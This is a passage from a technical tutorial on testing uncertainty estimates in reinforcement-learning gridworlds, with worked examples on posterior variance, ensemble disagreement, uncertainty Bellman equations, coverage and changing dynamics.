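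Even with nested datasets, uncertainty can still increase as data are added. After five payments in five visits to a chance tile, the posterior variance is 0.0153. If the sixth visit brings no payment, the variance rises to 0.0208, because the agent now has evidence that the tile is random. On a tile that pays 80% of the time, this happens after one in five such runs. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) states the rule that epistemic uncertainty should not rise as a dataset grows, but proves it only on average over the possible new observations. In the example, the agent assigns a probability of 6/7 to a sixth payment, and the average variance after the sixth visit is 0.0134, below 0.0153.

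The experimenter should repeat the sequence of growing datasets many times and average the results. A more exact check is to calculate the posterior spread for each dataset and see whether the agent's estimate follows it, including when the spread rises.

Fellaji and colleagues applied their rule to an ensemble of ten neural networks that classify images, adding examples to the training set at each step. They measured the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty by how much the networks' predictions differed. On handwritten digits, every increase in the data lowered the average estimate. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, only 42% of the increases did. Because exact Bayesian updating would obey the rule on average, they concluded that the networks approximated the posterior poorly.

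Testing on very small datasets can reveal errors that would otherwise be missed. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reports a similar experiment with ten larger networks on the same photographs. Epistemic uncertainty rose as images were added below a thousand, and fell as more were added above that. A test that started at a thousand images would have shown only the correct trend. In a gridworld, the test should start with no data, where the correct estimate is the spread of values under the prior.

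It is also easy to design an estimator whose estimates fall as data are added. To make the estimate high when data were scarce, Fellaji and colleagues changed the training so that each network slightly favoured a different class. The share of data increases that lowered the estimate on CIFAR10 then rose from 42% to 98%. The count-based estimate falls with every visit by construction. Young criticizes validating an estimator by showing that its estimates shrink with more data, and points out that at least one widely used estimator has this decay written into its formula. A falling estimate is therefore a minimum requirement, and the size of the estimate needs checking as well.

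### Two grids with convincing colour maps

Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021) wanted a program that recommends sepsis treatment in intensive care to report both kinds of uncertainty. In *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, they adapted the estimator of Clements and colleagues, which uses disagreement between neural networks as its epistemic estimate, and tried it first in two gridworlds.

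Festor and colleagues first used a seven-by-seven grid with deterministic moves. The agent learned from a replay buffer, a store of its past moves. They added each move from the central cell to the buffer with a probability of only 1%. This made data about that cell scarce without changing the grid's dynamics, so a correct epistemic estimate would be high there and a correct aleatoric estimate would be zero everywhere. On their colour map, the central cell had the highest epistemic uncertainty, and the aleatoric estimates were small and similar across the grid.

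The second grid had two rows of six cells, with a cliff between the start and the goal. Wind had a 20% chance of pushing the agent off the edge, whichever action it chose. The aleatoric estimates were higher where the wind could most affect the return and lower near the goal. The epistemic estimates were highest in the top right, which the agent had visited less often because it tended to fall before getting there.

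Both maps look as expected, but they are weak evidence about the size of the estimates. Festor and colleagues normalized the colours across the cells of a grid, so the colours show which cells have higher estimates but not how high those estimates are. If more data halved every estimate, the map would stay the same. For the aleatoric colours in the deterministic grid, they used a version of the grid with completely random moves as a reference, which helps to show that the estimates were small. They also warn that the remaining differences between cells are only noise, which the normalization makes more visible.

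The experimenter can calculate how much more uncertain the central cell should be than the others. Suppose the agent made 1,000 moves from each cell, but only 10 of those from the centre entered the buffer. With a flat prior on the probability that a move goes as intended, the posterior standard deviation is 0.077 after 10 successes in 10 moves and 0.001 after 1,000 in 1,000. The centre should therefore be about 77 times as uncertain as the other cells. If only 80% of moves succeeded, the ratio would be about 9.5. The central cell would be the brightest on a normalized map at either ratio, and even at a ratio of 2, so the map can't show whether the estimated ratio is correct.

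### An epistemic estimate that ignored the amount of data

Valdettaro and Faisal varied both the amount of data and the noise in a gridworld with a goal and a cliff. At every step, there was a fixed probability that the agent would be pushed down, whatever action it took. They collected data by repeatedly placing an agent in a random cell, having it take a random action and recording where it went. They then tracked the estimates for one chosen cell as the dataset grew, at three levels of noise.

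The paper's own Bayesian method, Algorithm 1 from the previous section, responded to both changes. Its epistemic estimate became small at every noise level as the data grew, and its aleatoric estimate was higher when the push was more probable. This is a useful check on the code, but a failure would have been surprising because the method calculates the posterior spread directly.

Valdettaro and Faisal also tested the 2021 method, with two adaptations. First, they used SARSA, a standard learning method, to estimate the value of the same fixed policy that their own method evaluated, whereas the original agent's policy changed during training as it learned which actions to take. Second, they trained the networks in a simulated grid, in which the probability of each move was its observed frequency in the dataset. They set the probability of a push at 0.5 and trained for 10,000 steps on each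 dataset.

The adapted method's epistemic estimate fell during training and ended small for every dataset. The smallest dataset had 25 observations, and the grid had 80 transitions by the paper's count, so at least 55 transitions were missing from the data. The estimate should have stayed high for a policy that depended on those transitions. It followed the training loss, which measures how badly the networks fitted their targets, rather than the amount of data.

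Valdettaro and Faisal concluded that the method measures uncertainty about the networks' parameters, which training removes, and not uncertainty about the dynamics. Suppose, for example, that an agent steps onto the ledge's windy tiles 21 times and never falls. The observed frequency of falling is zero, so the simulated ledge has no wind and is worth exactly 6. With enough training on it, the networks all arrive at 6. Their disagreement is then zero, because their training doesn't account for the possibility that the real ledge may be different. The Bayesian agent in the previous section that pooled the same 21 steps had a posterior standard deviation of 0.84.

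This result should count against the adapted method more than against the original. Any group of networks trained to convergence in a single simulated grid will agree, so the second adaptation made the outcome likely. Valdettaro and Faisal were also comparing a rival method with their own, on a task that suits theirs. Still, training in a model built from recorded data is close to the medical use Festor and colleagues had in mind, since their sepsis agent learned in an MDP adapted from patient records.

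Clements and colleagues had claimed less for the estimator. They wrote that in reinforcement learning it measures the "one-step" uncertainty of the training target, not the uncertainty of the total return, but is still useful for finding actions an agent has rarely tried.

### Separating the amount of data from the amount of training

The 2024 result also suggests another explanation for the first colour map from 2021. When moves from the central cell rarely entered the replay buffer, the networks had less data about that cell and also trained on it less often. They may have disagreed there because they had not finished learning, in which case the map would have looked the same even if the method measured only how much the networks had trained on each cell.

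An experimenter can separate the two explanations by keeping the amount of training constant. With 10 recorded moves from the centre and 1,000 from every other cell, the networks could train on each central move 100 times as often. Their disagreement about the centre would remain high if it came from the lack of data, and disappear if it came from the lack of training. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* takes a similar precaution by making the number of passes through the data inversely proportional to the size of the dataset, so that models with little data are not also undertrained.

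Young shows that disagreement among an ensemble's networks can disappear while the correct epistemic uncertainty stays the same. In one experiment, a hidden coin toss decided whether an outcome had a 10% or a 90% chance of being 1, and the training data contained no information about the toss. The correct epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 on an entropy scale throughout training, but the disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 early on to 0.00035 at the end. Every network had learned to predict 50%, the best single answer. In an ensemble that represented the uncertainty correctly, half the networks would have predicted 10% and the other half 90%.

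Disagreement can also be too large. For linear models with more parameters than data points, Young proves that the variance of the predictions is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights, which the person training the models chooses. A quick check in a gridworld is to double the starting weights and train again on the same data. If the epistemic estimate changes substantially, at least part of it comes from the training set-up.

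Some evidence also favours ensembles. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared two sources of disagreement between networks in classification tasks. They trained networks with different random seeds on the same data, and also on randomly reweighted versions of the data. Changing the seed affects only the training, while reweighting imitates collecting a different sample. Jain and Bates prove that a method combining both sources approaches the correct epistemic uncertainty as data accumulate, provided that the model can represent the truth and some technical conditions hold. In their tasks, differences between seeds accounted for most of the total, so an ordinary ensemble captured most of the epistemic uncertainty by varying only the seed.

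That finding does not justify the adapted method, because the balance between the two sources depends on the problem. In a small simulated grid, networks can train until the randomness of training has almost no effect, but the dataset may still be tiny. The balance can also shift as models grow. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats disagreement as only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty, and reports that it falls more slowly with scale than the invisible part. Disagreement in large ensembles therefore captures a greater share of the total, but its trend still differs from the total's.

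One possible repair is to build a different simulated grid for each network from a resampled version of the data, so that the networks disagree partly because their grids differ. This would not help on the ledge after 21 steps without a fall, because every resampled dataset would also contain no falls. Every simulated ledge would then be free of wind, and the networks would still agree on 6. A prior that allows for events the agent has not yet seen would solve this problem, as would adding a few invented falls to each network's data.

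### More noise can mean less aleatoric uncertainty

Adding noise does not always raise the aleatoric estimate, as the ledge example showed. The same is true of a single chance tile. The variance of its reward peaks at 0.25 when the probability of a reward is 0.5, and falls to 0.16 at 0.2 or 0.8 and to zero at 0 or 1.

In Valdettaro and Faisal's grid, the aleatoric estimate rose with the probability of a push across the values they tested, but at a probability of 1, when the push is certain, the correct estimate would be zero.

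Festor and colleagues' explanation for their cliff map is also not always true. They argued that aleatoric uncertainty is lower closer to the goal because the wind has fewer chances to push the agent off. Suppose that reaching the goal adds 1 point to the return, falling subtracts 1 point, nothing else affects the return, and the agent has to survive four gusts, each with a 20% chance of pushing it off.

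| Gusts still to come | Chance of reaching the goal | Standard deviation of the return |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 51% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.96 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 |

The standard deviation rises slightly after the first gust, because the two possible outcomes are then closer to equally likely. The difference would be hard to see on a colour map, but it would be much larger with stronger wind. An experimenter who relied on the intuitive rule could then reject a correct estimate. The safe procedure is to re-solve Sobel's equation for each noise level.

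### More noise also changes the correct epistemic estimate

Changing only the noise should also change the epistemic estimate, because an agent needs more observations to learn an average when individual results vary more. The next table shows the correct variances for three chance tiles, assuming a flat prior and observed payments exactly in proportion to the true probability.

| Probability of payment | True aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance after 100 observations | Observations needed for an epistemic variance of 0.0016 |
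|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0024 | 154 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.0016 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 22 |

After 100 observations, the correct epistemic variance is about 26 times as large on the first tile as on the last. On these tiles, the epistemic variance is exactly the agent's aleatoric estimate divided by 102, the number of observations plus two. A rise in the epistemic estimate when the world becomes noisier therefore does not by itself show that the agent has confused the two uncertainties.

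The epistemic estimate should change with the noise. The correct standard deviations for the three tiles are 0.049, 0.040 and 0.010, but the count-based figure is 0.1 for all of them. If a test required the epistemic estimate to ignore noise, the count-based figure would pass and an exact Bayesian agent would fail.

The last column of the table gives a way to change the noise alone. With 154 observations of the first tile, 100 of the second and 22 of the third, the correct epistemic variance is about 0.0016 for each tile, although the true aleatoric variances are very different. If an agent's epistemic estimates differ widely across these three datasets, the agent is reacting to the noise itself.

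In a larger grid, the two effects can combine in less obvious ways. The figures below are for the ledge path. They are calculated for an agent that knows the wind is the same on all three tiles, has observed 2,000 steps onto them, and has seen falls in the true proportion.

| Wind | True standard deviation of the return | Correct epistemic standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.80 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 3.97 | 0.13 |
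| 50% | 2.60 | 0.05 |

Both columns increase and then decrease. The probability of a fall is harder to estimate at 50% wind than at 5%, but at 50% the agent reaches the goal so rarely that a small error in this probability has little effect on the value.

These figures assume the same number of observations at each level of wind, which an agent collecting its own data would not have. In 1,000 trips along the ledge, it would step onto the third windy tile about 900 times with 5% wind, 640 times with 20% and 250 times with 50%, because stronger wind would make it fall more often before getting there. Changing the wind would therefore also change the data. This happened in the top right of Festor and colleagues' cliff grid, which the agent visited less because of its falls. Valdettaro and Faisal avoided the problem by placing the agent in a random cell for each observation, so the wind did not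 affect how often they sampled each cell.

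## Scoring estimates across many known MDPs

An epistemic estimate can rank the states correctly from most to least uncertain, have the right size, or give the right distribution of possible values. Each needs its own score, because an estimate can do well on one and badly on another. Coverage is the share of cases in which a stated interval contains the true value. A correct agent is guaranteed to have the stated coverage only on average over many MDPs drawn from its prior, and its coverage on one fixed grid can be zero.

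### Ranking the states

The agent from the earlier example walked the ledge seven times without falling and has a separate flat prior for each windy tile. Its exact posterior standard deviation of the value is 1.08 at the start, 1.06 on the first windy tile, 0.89 on the second and 0 on the third, where the last move always succeeds.

Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the estimates. If there are no ties, it is

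ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of states and d is the difference between a state's position in the agent's ranking and its position in the correct one. A score of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. An agent that reports 10.8, 10.6, 8.9 and 0 scores 1, although its estimates are ten times too large. An agent that reports 1.06, 1.08, 0.89 and 0 has swapped the first two states and scores only 0.8, although none of its estimates is off by more than 0.02.

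An agent can also get a perfect ranking by reporting its aleatoric estimate as its epistemic one. With 5% wind, the true standard deviations of the return in these four states are 2.80, 2.52, 1.96 and 0, which is the same order, so the agent would score 1. The experimenter can prevent this by collecting uneven data. If the agent knows that the wind is 5% on the first two tiles but still has data from only seven steps onto the third, the correct epistemic figures are 0.81 at the start, 0.85 on the first tile and 0.89 on the second. The aleatoric ranking then scores only 0.2.

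Outside gridworlds, researchers often have no better test than a ranking. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) evaluates uncertainty scores for robot-control policies by how strongly high uncertainty correlates with low success across tasks. The best two scores reached rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.75. A score that reflects mainly aleatoric uncertainty reached 0.43, and one based on disagreement between two policies reached 0.37. The 0.06 difference between these last two is well within the variation between training runs. A robot can fail at a task through chance or ignorance, so a correlation with success can't show which kind of uncertainty a score measures.

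Some uncertainty estimates barely rank the states. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) examines neural networks trained by temporal-difference learning, which updates each state's value from the current estimate for the next state. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the standard version gave nearly the same uncertainty for familiar and unfamiliar states. Such an estimate could have the right average size and still not help an agent decide where to explore.

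### The size of the estimate

A simple score for size is the relative error in variance, which is the agent's variance minus the posterior variance, divided by the posterior variance. Where the posterior variance is zero, as on the third windy tile, the experimenter has to use the plain difference instead.

The experimenter can find the posterior variance by sampling whole MDPs, as an earlier section described, or sometimes from an uncertainty Bellman equation, which carries uncertainty back from later states to earlier ones. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derived a version that gives an upper bound on the posterior variance. Luis and colleagues later found one that gives the variance exactly, under assumptions discussed below:

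U = γ²u + γ²T̄U

U lists the posterior variance of each state's value, T̄ is the transition matrix averaged over the posterior, and u lists the local uncertainties. Sobel's equation has the same form but gives the variance of the return in one known MDP, whereas this one gives the variance of the value across MDPs drawn from the agent's posterior.

The ledge shows what the local uncertainty has to contain. The value of a state there is −1 + pV′, where p is the unknown probability of surviving the next gust and V′ is the unknown value of the next tile. If p and V′ are independent, the variance of the value is

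Var(pV′) = (mean of V′)² × Var(p) + (mean of p²) × Var(V′)

The first term comes from not knowing the wind on the next tile, and the second from not knowing that tile's value. The tightest earlier bound, from Zhou and colleagues (2020), multiplies Var(V′) by the mean of p instead of the mean of p². Because p is at most 1, p² is never larger than p, so the bound is too high unless p is certain to be 0 or 1 or the agent already knows V′.

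After seven successful steps onto each tile, the mean of p is 0.889 and the mean of p² is 0.8. The calculation runs backwards from the goal.

| State | Variance from the next tile's wind | Exact posterior variance | Earlier bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| second windy tile | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| first windy tile | 0.48 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| start | 0.27 | 1.17 | 1.33 |

At the start, the exact variance is 0.27 + 0.8 × 1.12. The bound is 0.27 + 0.889 × 1.20, which is 14% too high. The bound's error grows with the number of uncertain steps because each step adds its own excess to the excess passed back from later steps.

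In the small example from Luis and colleagues mentioned earlier, two transition probabilities each have two equally likely values. The following process fits their figures. From the start, the agent reaches a middle state with probability 0.6 or 0.7, and from there a state worth 100 with probability 0.4 or 0.5. Otherwise it gets nothing. The value at the start is then 24, 28, 30 or 35, and the variance of these four numbers is 15.7.

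In the middle state, the value is 40 or 50, with a variance of 25, and the bound is exact because the agent knows what the next state is worth. At the start, uncertainty about the first probability contributes 5.1. The bound adds 0.65 × 25, for a total of 21.3, while the exact calculation adds 0.425 × 25, for a total of 15.7. The bound is about 36% too high in variance, or 17% in standard deviation. A report of a test should state which of the two it uses.

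The exact equation keeps the average probability of 0.65 as its multiplier and makes up for the excess by lowering the local uncertainty, which is −0.6 at the start in this example. The local uncertainty can be negative because it is only a correction, and the final variance is still positive.

Other estimates are further from the posterior variance. O'Donoghue and colleagues' bound replaces the unknown values of later states with the largest possible value. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) includes a version for neural networks that uses the whole disagreement about a state's value as its local uncertainty, because the theoretically correct figure was often too small to train on. This version therefore counts uncertainty about later states more than once. The table shows the estimates from all of these methods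 at the start of the ledge, with 9 as the largest possible value.

| Method | Standard deviation at the start | Variance relative to the exact figure |
|---|---|---|
| exact posterior | 1.08 | 1 |
| bound by Zhou and colleagues | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| whole disagreement as local uncertainty | 1.67 | 2.4 |
| original bound of 2018 | 4.66 | 19 |

Such figures may still help an agent explore, but an experimenter should not use them as the correct answer.

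Adding up standard deviations instead of variances also gives an uncertainty estimate the wrong size. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare an action that leads to one uncertain reward with an action that leads to a chain of ten smaller ones. They chose the rewards so that the agent is equally uncertain about the two actions after trying each the same number of times. A common exploration bonus adds the standard deviations along the chain, which makes the second action look √10, or about 3.2, times as uncertain as it is. The agent would have to try that action ten times as often for the two bonuses to be equal.

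### Grids where the agent can return to a cell

The exact equation requires independent beliefs about different states and no repeat visits within an episode. The ledge path satisfies both conditions if each tile has its own prior. Most gridworlds violate the second condition because an agent can step back, walk in a circle, or bump into a wall and stay where it is.

Even a world without loops can violate the no-loops assumption, because the assumption concerns the MDPs the agent considers possible. Luis and colleagues note that a Dirichlet prior violates it. A flat Dirichlet prior gives some probability to a move from any state to any other, including states the agent has already left.

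Suppose an agent is stuck in mud and loses 1 point each time it tries to get out. Its chance of success is the same on every attempt, either 50% or 25%, and the agent considers the two equally likely. The value is then −2 or −4, with a variance of 1. The exact equation gives only 0.29, and the supposed upper bound gives 0.38, which is also below the true variance. Both treat the uncertainty about one attempt as unrelated to the uncertainty about the next, but the same unknown chance applies to every attempt, so an error in estimating it affects them all.

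O'Donoghue and colleagues mention a standard way to remove loops by making a separate copy of each state for every time step. A ten-cell grid with episodes of 40 steps becomes an MDP with 400 states. However, the copies of a cell share their unknown probabilities. If the experimenter gives each attempt to leave the mud its own independent probability of success, the variance falls to 0.19, even further from the correct answer.

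With loops, the equation can also produce a negative variance. Luis and colleagues prevent this by replacing any negative local uncertainty with zero. In their small example, this would raise the answer from 15.7 to 16.25, which is still much closer to the correct value than 21.3. It doesn't fix the mud example, where the local uncertainty is already positive and the answer is too low. For a grid with loops, it is better to sample whole MDPs, which takes more computation but requires neither assumption.

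### The shape of the distribution

Two distributions can have the same average and variance and still be very different. The Wasserstein distance compares the whole distributions. With equal numbers of samples from each, it is the average gap between samples when both lists are sorted and paired in order, smallest with smallest. It is in the same units as the value.

In the example above, the posterior has the values 24, 28, 30 and 35. Suppose an agent reports that the value is either 25.3 or 33.2, with equal probability. Its average and variance are correct, so it has no error in size. But the gaps between the posterior values and the reported ones are 1.3, 2.7, 3.2 and 1.8. The Wasserstein distance is the average of these gaps, 2.25, which is more than half the posterior standard deviation of 3.96.

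In *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) used this distance in a gridworld of three connected rooms of 5×5 cells each. Their method estimates quantiles, the values below which given percentages of the distribution fall. It repeatedly draws an MDP from the posterior and moves each quantile slightly up or down to fit the reward plus the estimated quantiles of the next states.

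The researchers collected data with the optimal policy, stopping at three points to estimate 100 quantiles of the value at the starting cell. The estimates were close to the reference after one episode, when the distribution was wide, and after 100 episodes, when it was narrow. A small error remained however long the method ran, which they attribute to the loops in the grid. This error was typically lowest near the median and highest at the extreme quantiles.

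An estimate like this is more reliable for the typical value than for the worst case. The central 90% interval runs from the 5% to the 95% quantile, so it depends on the ends of the distribution, where the estimate is less accurate. A cautious agent that chooses actions by their worst plausible value depends only on the lower end.

The "true" distribution in this experiment is the exact posterior distribution of the value. The grid itself has only one true value at the starting cell, which the researchers plotted separately as a vertical line. Because the method received the posterior over MDPs as an input, the distance measures how accurately the method converts beliefs about the dynamics into beliefs about the value. The distance could have been just as small even if the prior had been badly wrong.

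Another experiment in the same paper shows how loops affect the error. It uses a small MDP with a setting, from 0 to 1, that controls how strongly a later state's value depends on the unknown probability that also governs the current move. At 0, the errors in all ten quantiles stayed close to zero. As the setting increased, the Wasserstein distance grew steadily but remained fairly small.

### Coverage and a tile that always pays

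Coverage compares an agent's estimates with the true MDP, whereas the scores so far compare them with a calculated posterior. The agent gives an interval that it believes has a 90% chance of containing the true quantity, and the experimenter measures how often it does. If the proportion is well below 90%, the agent is overconfident.

If a chance tile pays 1 on every visit, an agent that began with a flat prior has the posterior Beta(11, 1) after ten visits. The probability that the chance of payment is below x is then x¹¹, so the central 90% interval runs from 0.05^(1/11) to 0.95^(1/11), or from 0.762 to 0.995. The interval excludes the true chance, 1.

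Even after 1,000 rewards in 1,000 visits, the interval runs from 0.99701 to 0.99995. Its upper end after n visits is 0.95^(1/(n + 1)), which is always below 1. Coverage at this tile is therefore zero for any amount of data, even though the agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly and its estimate is nearly perfect.

The estimate approaches the truth no faster than the interval shrinks. The posterior mean is 1/(n + 2) below the true value of 1, and the posterior standard deviation is almost the same size, in line with the faster of the two rates that Ma and Lee proved. The true value therefore always stays about one standard deviation above the mean, just outside an interval that leaves out the top 5% of the distribution.

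Coverage can be quite different on other tiles. The next table shows the same agent's coverage after ten visits, averaged over all possible results of those visits.

| True chance of payment | Coverage of the central 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 0.8 | 97% |
| 0.97 | 74% |
| 0.99 | 90% |
| 1 | 0% |
| drawn at random from the flat prior | 90% |

The last row is exact, as it must be when the true chance is drawn from the agent's own prior. Tiles with too much coverage balance those with too little, and chances close enough to 0 or 1 to have no coverage make up only about 1% of the prior.

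On a fixed grid, these figures may be far from 90% even when the agent is correct. Many gridworlds have deterministic moves, and in Festor and colleagues' seven-by-seven grid every move was deterministic. In such a grid, a correct agent with a flat prior on each move's probability of success would have zero coverage for every move. Coverage of values can also be zero. On a ledge without wind, the true value is 6, the highest the agent considers possible, so a central interval always excludes it.

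The result also depends on how the agent forms its interval. The shortest interval that holds 90% of Beta(11, 1) runs from 0.811 to 1, which includes the true value. An agent that reports only a mean and a standard deviation might use the mean plus or minus 1.64 standard deviations, which gives 0.79 to 1.04. On the tile that always pays, both of these intervals have 100% coverage and the central interval has 0%, although all three come from the same posterior.

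A different prior can also solve the problem. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of one half to the tile always giving a reward and spreads the other half evenly over all other reward probabilities. After ten rewards, it is 92% sure that the tile always gives one, and its central interval runs from 0.955 to 1. This prior suits gridworlds better than a flat one, but the experimenter has to choose it before seeing the results.

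Testing many cells of one grid does not replace testing many grids. If the agent has been lucky on the second windy tile, it will also overestimate the value of the first tile and the start, so its errors in these states are not independent. A single misleading observation might produce a coverage of 60% across ten cells.

### How many MDPs a test needs

When each MDP supplies one interval and the true coverage is 90%, the standard error of the measured coverage is √(0.09/N), where N is the number of MDPs. This is 3 percentage points with 100 MDPs, 1.9 with 250, and 1 with 900. Detecting that an agent's true coverage is 50% rather than 90% takes few trials, but distinguishing 88% from 90% takes thousands.

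Valdettaro and Faisal considered gridworlds convenient for interpreting results but "not adequate for repeated experimentation" on many different true environments. For repeated trials, they used MDPs with five states, five actions and no spatial layout. They drew each row of transition probabilities from a flat Dirichlet prior over all five states. The rewards were random but stayed the same throughout. For each dataset size, from one to ten observations of every state-action pair, they generated 250 MDPs and one dataset per MDP.

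They used these MDPs to compare how well different policies performed, and reported uncertainty estimates only for the gridworld and for an MDP built from intensive-care records, whose true dynamics are unknown. The 250 MDPs would be well suited to measuring coverage, since their true probabilities come from the prior and a five-state MDP takes almost no time to solve.

However, transitions in these MDPs are much noisier than in most gridworlds, where a move usually goes where the agent intended. In a row drawn from a flat Dirichlet prior over five states, the most likely next state has an average probability of only 46%. An agent could have good coverage in these MDPs and poor coverage where moves almost always succeed. A compromise is to keep the cells and walls of a grid and draw only a few quantities at random, such as the wind on each tile.

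### A test on 100 random grids

Automatically generated gridworlds allow repeated trials. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tested uncertainty estimates on 100 random eight-by-eight grids. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers the rewards an expert is pursuing from the expert's actions. The program was given each grid's dynamics but not its rewards, so the posterior was over rewards instead of transition probabilities.

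Bajgar and colleagues drew a reward for every cell from a normal distribution with a mean of −1. The agent saw five demonstrations of five steps each, so it saw the expert act in at most 25 of the 64 cells. The expert usually chose good actions but sometimes made mistakes. They compared their own method, QVIRL, with an older method, AVRIL, which also approximates the posterior. They used ValueWalk, a slower method that samples from the posterior itself, as the reference.

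| Method | Wasserstein distance from ValueWalk | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | Log density of the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0 | 88.8% | 91.0% | −2.43 |
| QVIRL | 0.49 | 90.1% | 91.3% | −2.44 |
| AVRIL | 1.70 | 52.1% | 72.7% | −7.57 |

The log density in the last column is the logarithm of the probability density that the method assigned to the true reward. It is higher when the distribution is narrow and centered near the true reward.

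AVRIL was clearly overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward only about half the time, even though Bajgar and colleagues had given it an advantage by tuning one of its settings on separate grids. In a further three-by-three grid, its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine cells, where the posterior samples had standard deviations between 40 and 64.

QVIRL's coverage of 90.1% is closer to the stated 90% than ValueWalk's 88.8%, even though QVIRL is the approximation and its distribution differs measurably from the reference. Coverage close to the stated level therefore doesn't show that a distribution is correct.

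ValueWalk's 88.8% is also about three standard errors below 90%, which would be surprising for exact samples from a correct posterior. The way the grids were built may explain part of the gap. The 10% of cells with the highest rewards became terminal, meaning they ended the episode. The agent knew which cells were terminal, but its prior did not reflect that these cells tended to have high rewards.

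### Whether the agent's own prior makes the test too easy

Apart from this detail, the agent's prior for the rewards was the same normal distribution that had generated them. Similarly, the true probabilities in Valdettaro and Faisal's synthetic MDPs were drawn from the flat Dirichlet distribution used as the prior. Tests like these remove one of the main sources of error in practice, a prior that doesn't fit the world.

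It also allows an agent to have perfect coverage without learning anything. An agent that ignored the demonstrations and always reported the prior would have 90% coverage of the rewards. If the prior's standard deviation is taken as 3, the agent's log density would be about −2.52, only slightly worse than ValueWalk's −2.43. The small gap suggests that 25 steps of demonstration revealed little about the reward of a typical cell.

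Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL's posterior goes back to the prior when one setting is too low, and shrinks towards a single estimate when that setting is too high. With a low enough setting, AVRIL would have had coverage near 90% and learned almost nothing, so coverage needs a second score that rewards narrow intervals, such as the log density or the distance from the exact posterior. It also helps to report coverage separately for cells with little data and cells with a lot.

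A test on worlds drawn from the agent's own prior is still worth running first. If the agent fails, the prior can't be the reason, so there must be an error in the calculation or the approximation. The next step is to draw the worlds from a different distribution. For example, suppose an agent with a flat prior visits each chance tile ten times. If the true chances are spread evenly between 90% and 100%, its central 90% interval contains the true chance 84% of the time. If they are spread evenly between 98% and 100%, as they might be for moves in an orderly grid, that falls to 68%.

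These lower figures are for an exact Bayesian agent, so they measure the effect of the prior alone. If an approximate agent with the same prior has 68% coverage in the same worlds, it may be calculating correctly, but 40% coverage would mean it has an additional fault. For an ensemble of neural networks with no stated prior, the experimenter can't separate the effect of the prior from other faults this way. The best available check is to test the ensemble on several distributions of worlds and report its coverage for each.

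## Changing the dynamics after the agent has learned

In the tests described so far, the rules of the grid stayed fixed. An experimenter can also change the transition table after the agent has learned and see how its uncertainty estimates respond. High epistemic uncertainty is not always the correct response, because an agent that knows a cell well and assumes the rules never change has no reason to doubt its estimate until new observations arrive. As they arrive, the agent can grow more confident while its estimate is still wrong.

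### Three changes and the correct response to each

| Change | Effect on the true values | Correct response if the agent assumes fixed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| opening a cell the agent has never visited | the agent can now reach the cell | epistemic uncertainty about the cell is already high, and stays high until the agent visits it |
| altering what usually happens in a familiar cell | the value changes at once | none at first, then a gradual change as data arrive |
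| altering only the noise in a familiar cell | the aleatoric uncertainty changes at once | the aleatoric estimate changes gradually as data arrive |

Suppose the experimenter walls off a chance tile during training and removes the wall afterwards. With a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation of the tile's probability of reward is 0.29 both before and after the wall is removed. If the agent reports a much smaller value, its estimate is faulty, and the experimenter could have discovered this without removing the wall.

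Removing a wall can also change the result of a move from a familiar cell. If the agent has walked into the wall from that cell 100 times and stayed in place each time, it should be nearly certain that the same move will leave it there again. To test only the newly opened cell, the experimenter should place the agent inside it.

To change only the noise, the experimenter has to keep the average the same. Suppose a tile always led to a cell worth exactly 5, and now leads with equal probability to a cell worth 0 or a cell worth 10. The value is still 5, but the variance of the return rises from 0 to 25. An agent with a flat Dirichlet prior over the three cells and 100 visits before the change estimates this variance at 0.5. After 20 visits to the altered tile, ten with each result, its estimate is 4.4, and it needs about 100 visits to get halfway to the true variance. Its epistemic standard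 deviation should also rise, from 0.07 to 0.19 over the first 20 visits.

### A familiar tile that changes

The chance tile from the earlier examples gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. After 80 rewards in 100 visits, an agent with a flat prior estimates the tile's value at 0.794, with a standard deviation of 0.040. The experimenter then changes the true probability to 0.5. The next table is for the case where exactly half of the visits after the change give a reward.

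| Visits since the switch | Estimated value (true value 0.5) | Posterior standard deviation | Error in standard deviations | Estimated aleatoric variance (true value 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.794 | 0.040 | 7.4 | 0.162 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.039 | 6.3 | 0.188 |
| 50 | 0.697 | 0.037 | 5.3 | 0.210 |
| 198 | 0.600 | 0.028 | 3.5 | 0.239 |
| 800 | 0.533 | 0.017 | 2.0 | 0.249 |

The estimate takes 198 further visits to fall to 0.6. By then the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.028, so the agent has become more confident even though its estimate is still 20% too high. The delay also grows with the number of visits made before the switch. If the agent had made 10,000 instead of 100, it would need about 20,000 more to reach 0.6.

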